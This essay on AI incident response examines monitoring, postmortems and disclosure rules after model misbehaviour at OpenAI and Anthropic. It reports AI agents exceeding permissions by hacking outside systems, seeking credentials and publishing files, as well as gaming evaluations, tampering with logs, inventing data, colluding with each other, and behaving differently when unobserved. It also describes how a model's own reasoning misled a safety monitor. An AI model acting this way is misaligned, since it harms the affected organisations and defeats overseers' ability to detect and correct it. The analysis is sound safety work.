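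Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the monitoring covered in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring can flag an action, stall it if it is risky, and alert a person. Whoever wants to continue must then justify doing so, and stalling one action is much less disruptive than stopping a whole run.

A stop rule's value depends on how often monitoring detects a problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Even an excellent stop rule would have done nothing about those 20. The attacks may have been harder to spot than most real misbehavior, and the results concern a finished model, not one in training. The nonprofit evaluator METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's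 system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

There is less public evidence about Google DeepMind. Neither Yates nor the Gemini safety team said who could stop a training run because of the model's behavior, and the published safety frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied don't specify who can order a pause. This makes the fourth premise hard to judge for both companies. Anthropic assesses its models' alignment during training, but it is less clear whether the people doing this can stop a run at short notice.

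### Hazards that page nobody

OpenAI's top-priority alerts are for likely violations of critical security boundaries. The model in the programming example edits test files that it has permission to edit, so it might never trigger one, even as its cheating spreads. A model that learns to flatter people doesn't cross a security boundary either.

A disposition can also go unnoticed because the model has had no chance to act on it. The Olmo models, for example, had no colleagues to falsely blame during training.

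OpenAI's monitors also read a model's written reasoning, so they might catch a plan before the model carries it out. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. But a model doesn't usually write plans for a situation that hasn't come up.

A training run without alerts is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful disposition, and a 20% chance that such a model would reveal it during training and trigger an alert. If the run finishes without an alert, the chance that the model has the disposition falls only to about 8%.

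OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. These failures appeared after the model was in use, but a company could run the new evaluations on checkpoints of the next model while it trains.

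A bad result could then page the same three teams as a dangerous action. They could take longer than half an hour to decide, as long as the checkpoint stayed on the cluster and nobody was using it.

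## Postmortems when the fault is in the model's behavior

AI companies now publish postmortems about models that gave worse answers or broke rules, as well as about outages. In some cases the model was sound and the software around it had a bug, and the usual postmortem method works well for these. It works less well when the fault came from training, because the team then has to explain a tendency in the model's behavior instead of finding a broken part.

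### Bad answers from a sound model

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the software that served the models, not to the trained parameters.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first one, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

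The second bug, a bad configuration on one type of chip, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer. The third bug was in the code that picks out the most probable next tokens, and it sometimes made that code return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

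Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of bad requests must also have made the problems harder to detect. If misrouted answers scored 20 points lower on some test, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.16 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Even misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2 points, and the standard error on a 500-question test is about 2 points.

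Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't reported them. Complaints spiked on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. Anthropic fixed the routing 30 days after the bug appeared, on September 4. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

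In April 2026, Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It covers three changes to Claude Code, one of which wasn't a bug. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. An SRE with a latency target would have counted this as an improvement, but users said the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

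The second change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every turn after that, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing. The code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. They took more than a week to find the cause.

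The third was an instruction telling Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no drop in any score. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic now requires a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and more of its staff will use the public version.

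Both accounts are about serving, so they aren't evidence about what a model learns in training. They do show that an evaluation tests the configuration engineers give it, which may differ from the one users get.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI had already published a postmortem on a fault caused by training. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

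OpenAI trains such updates with a reward that combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

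A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. Now suppose two changes each lower the main signal's weight by 15 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.695 to 0.64, so a team that tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Together they lower the weight to 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training begins to reinforce flattery.

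The finished update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of deception mainly to track progress.

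OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease, and it launched the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call." The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

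This was a good response by SRE standards, and it was possible because the company still had an earlier model that behaved better. But that model wasn't necessarily safe. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o kept contributing to users' delusions and other serious harm after the rollback, though the essay is angry and, by its own description, hastily written.

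OpenAI promised to treat behavior, including deception and personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the concern is based on testers' impressions and the metrics look good. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is some evidence that behavior can now stop a release, but that model had fallen short in alignment tests. When a model passes every test, it is harder to hold it back because a few experienced people dislike it, and no published case shows OpenAI doing so.

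### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

Millions of people had used the product in the GPT-4o postmortem, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the fault. A model's misbehavior inside a company is easier to keep private. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted rules for disclosing such misbehavior and published them, with reports on six cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

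*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a range of cases. One unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model looked for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and invented financial data when it couldn't get the real figures. In two cases, models put files on public websites without permission. The other two cases come from training. In one, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, models working on separate training exercises used an internal software store to pass each other requests and answers.

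These may not have interrupted any training runs, so an ordinary list of outages could have omitted them all. The oldest happened in October 2025, but OpenAI says it observed all six in the six months before September 2026, so the company may have taken months to notice that one.

Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, who decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organizations, can take longer, though the company may publish an initial notice in the meantime. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details.

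The deadlines resemble an SLO for postmortems, and they are a real improvement over publishing whenever it suits the company. But they don't limit how long a problem can go unnoticed, so a company could meet every deadline while failing to find most of its cases.

OpenAI says it will lean toward disclosing incidents even when it isn't sure they matter. That is sensible, because several of these cases did little harm but, like near-misses, may be early signs of something worse.

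### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic has published the most detailed postmortem of a model's behavior so far, and in it the company withdraws its first explanation. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises.

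Anthropic initially considered these incidents closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, which the company took as a sign that they had attacked real targets by mistake. If so, the obvious remedy was to disconnect the exercises from the internet.

On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have relied on the models' own accounts. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

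The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software and used a login it obtained that way to enter another company's database. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognize a real system.

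A separate incident supports the new diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorized actions. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration can't explain that case.

The investigators then looked for a cause in training. They found no single cause, but Anthropic now thinks that leaving out a small set of exercises designed to improve alignment was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior. One such exercise might make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting that. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first was trained on these exercises. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but by no more than training runs normally differ. Employees found the second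 version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

OpenAI had made much the same choice with GPT-4o when it gave users' clear preference more weight than a weak warning about the model's behavior. In Anthropic's defense, a company can't reject every version that looks slightly worse, because one of two equally well-behaved models will nearly always score a little lower by chance. It's better to use a test large enough to show whether a small difference is real, or one aimed more closely at the behavior in question. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, but it has since added such a test.

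The two companies' cases differ most in how long the problem stayed hidden.

| Case | What revealed it | Cause | Time until discovery or first fix | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's answers, 2025 | Users complained | Three bugs in serving | 8 to 30 days | Continuous quality tests |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users complained | A setting, a bug and an instruction | 4 to 34 days | Broader tests before changes |
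| GPT-4o, 2025 | Feedback after launch | Changes in training | 3 days | Previous model restored; behavior can block a launch |
| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | Anthropic searched its records | Misconfiguration and the models' behavior | Up to 7 months | Isolation, monitoring and more alignment training |

Users notice problems quickly, though they aren't always right about the cause. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to make better use of their reactions. A reasoning model reads how people respond to ChatGPT and works out what ChatGPT did wrong.

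Training runs have no users, and neither did the exercises in which Claude broke into other companies' systems. The earliest break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

### Is the model a faulty part or an actor?

A blameless postmortem relies on engineers to explain honestly why their actions seemed right at the time.

Anthropic's July report shows what can go wrong when investigators extend the same trust to a model. Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation, which made the attack look like an honest mistake. When Anthropic questioned the model later, its answers were inconsistent. It was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

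The model's account can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the actions as having no real stakes.

Treating the model as a part of the system gives investigators better evidence. Anthropic could rerun Claude many times with one fact changed to see whether the outage happens again, which is impossible with an engineer. Such experiments require access to the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and closed it to researchers. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it also kept investigators from getting the best evidence.

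Unlike a faulty chip, a model can give reasons for its errors and respond to clues about who is watching. Investigators therefore have to consider what information the model had and how it used it, as they would with a person.

The practical reason for avoiding blame is that punishment encourages concealment, and this also applies to models in one respect. If a company used a model's admissions as a basis for penalties in training, later models could admit less.

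Blaming the model as "reckless" can also protect the people who chose its training exercises, approved its release and gave it access to the internet. Blaming only the misconfiguration is no better, because it leaves out the model's tendency to attack. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, attributes the incidents to both weak controls and models that advanced faster than the company expected.

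The most useful approach is to treat the model's choice as an event to explain, then ask which human decisions made it likely. Anthropic does this when it discusses the missing alignment exercises, describing the decision, what the staff knew and why they were wrong, without naming anyone. This is an ordinary blameless postmortem, and it doesn't require the investigators to believe the model.

### When retraining fixes the cause

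Replacing an engineer after an outage doesn't fix a badly designed tool, because the next engineer will use it too. Retraining a model has the same weakness if the company keeps the grader and the exercises that caused the problem. To count as a root-cause fix, retraining has to change whatever produced the behavior, and the company needs some evidence that it has identified the cause correctly.

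Anthropic took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider set of alignment exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the model trained with the wider set averaged 2.8, and the released version averaged 4.1. The added exercises probably helped, since both later versions started from the same checkpoint. But this is only partial evidence about the cause, because the exercises could reduce biased reasoning whatever produced it.

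Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning during training and found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training attempts. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding it. Some computer exercises were broken and had no permitted solution, and in these Mythos 5 occasionally guessed passwords or made up data on the grounds that nothing was real. Anthropic has repaired or removed many of these exercises, which is closer to a root-cause fix, although it is unclear how much the broken exercises contributed to the break-ins.

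Reward hacking is another possible cause. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models in it. None of them carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. This makes it more plausible that removing exploitable exercises from training prevents some serious misbehavior, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the real incidents.

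Newer models do better but still aren't reliably safe. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, and nobody knows how well the result predicts their behavior in a real situation. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning when it trained these models, so the improvement was a side effect of other changes. The company has since added tests for this behavior to its standard pre-release checks, so it is more likely to notice if another change undoes the improvement.

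In the third serving bug from 2025, engineers removed a workaround because they thought they understood the cause, and exposed a deeper bug. A company that retrains a model should similarly keep the isolation and monitoring that would contain the old behavior if it returned. Anthropic has added monitors that halt training and evaluation runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

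Some critics think companies too often stop at containment. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for pausing a long-running model in July 2026 and describing the failures in detail. But he argues that people have become numb to misaligned models and expect companies to respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use. Better barriers reduce the damage from a model that will get around its instructions whenever it can, but they don't change its tendency to do so.

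### Who decides what to publish

Companies mostly choose which of these incidents the public learns about. OpenAI announced its reporting rules after outsiders exposed a case it hadn't disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

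Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on a forgotten wiki don't clearly fit either category. The new rules cover such cases better. However, if employees think the company should disclose an incident and their colleagues overrule them, they can appeal only to senior leadership, who reportedly knew about the wiki incident and said nothing.

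Published cases are also a biased sample. They include only problems that somebody noticed, so the detection times in the table are probably shorter than those for misbehavior in general. Six reports from one company and four from another don't show which company's models behave worse, because a company that searches harder will find more.

Anthropic reported how much it searched. It first had AI agents review about 141,000 records of hacking evaluations, but this search missed a set of records that included the fourth break-in. The company discovered the missing set while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, so preparing for an outside investigation improved its own. It later widened the search to 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the company found nothing else as severe.

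The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to keep logs of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, including what motivated the models and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows the value and the limits of outside access. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings under the same title. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every exercise in the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with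 logs.

That is much more than a count of affected systems, and it came from people outside OpenAI. But OpenAI decided which week counted as the incident, and the claim that rewarded cheating had risen during training comes from OpenAI's technical report. The outsiders checked what the agents did more thoroughly than they could check how the agents came to behave that way.

Companies also keep some control over what outsiders publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, not the evidence behind it. METR had much greater access for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic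 in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check those conclusions themselves.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four break-ins is broader than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR could therefore question the people who chose the less cautious version of Mythos 5, as well as study what the model did.
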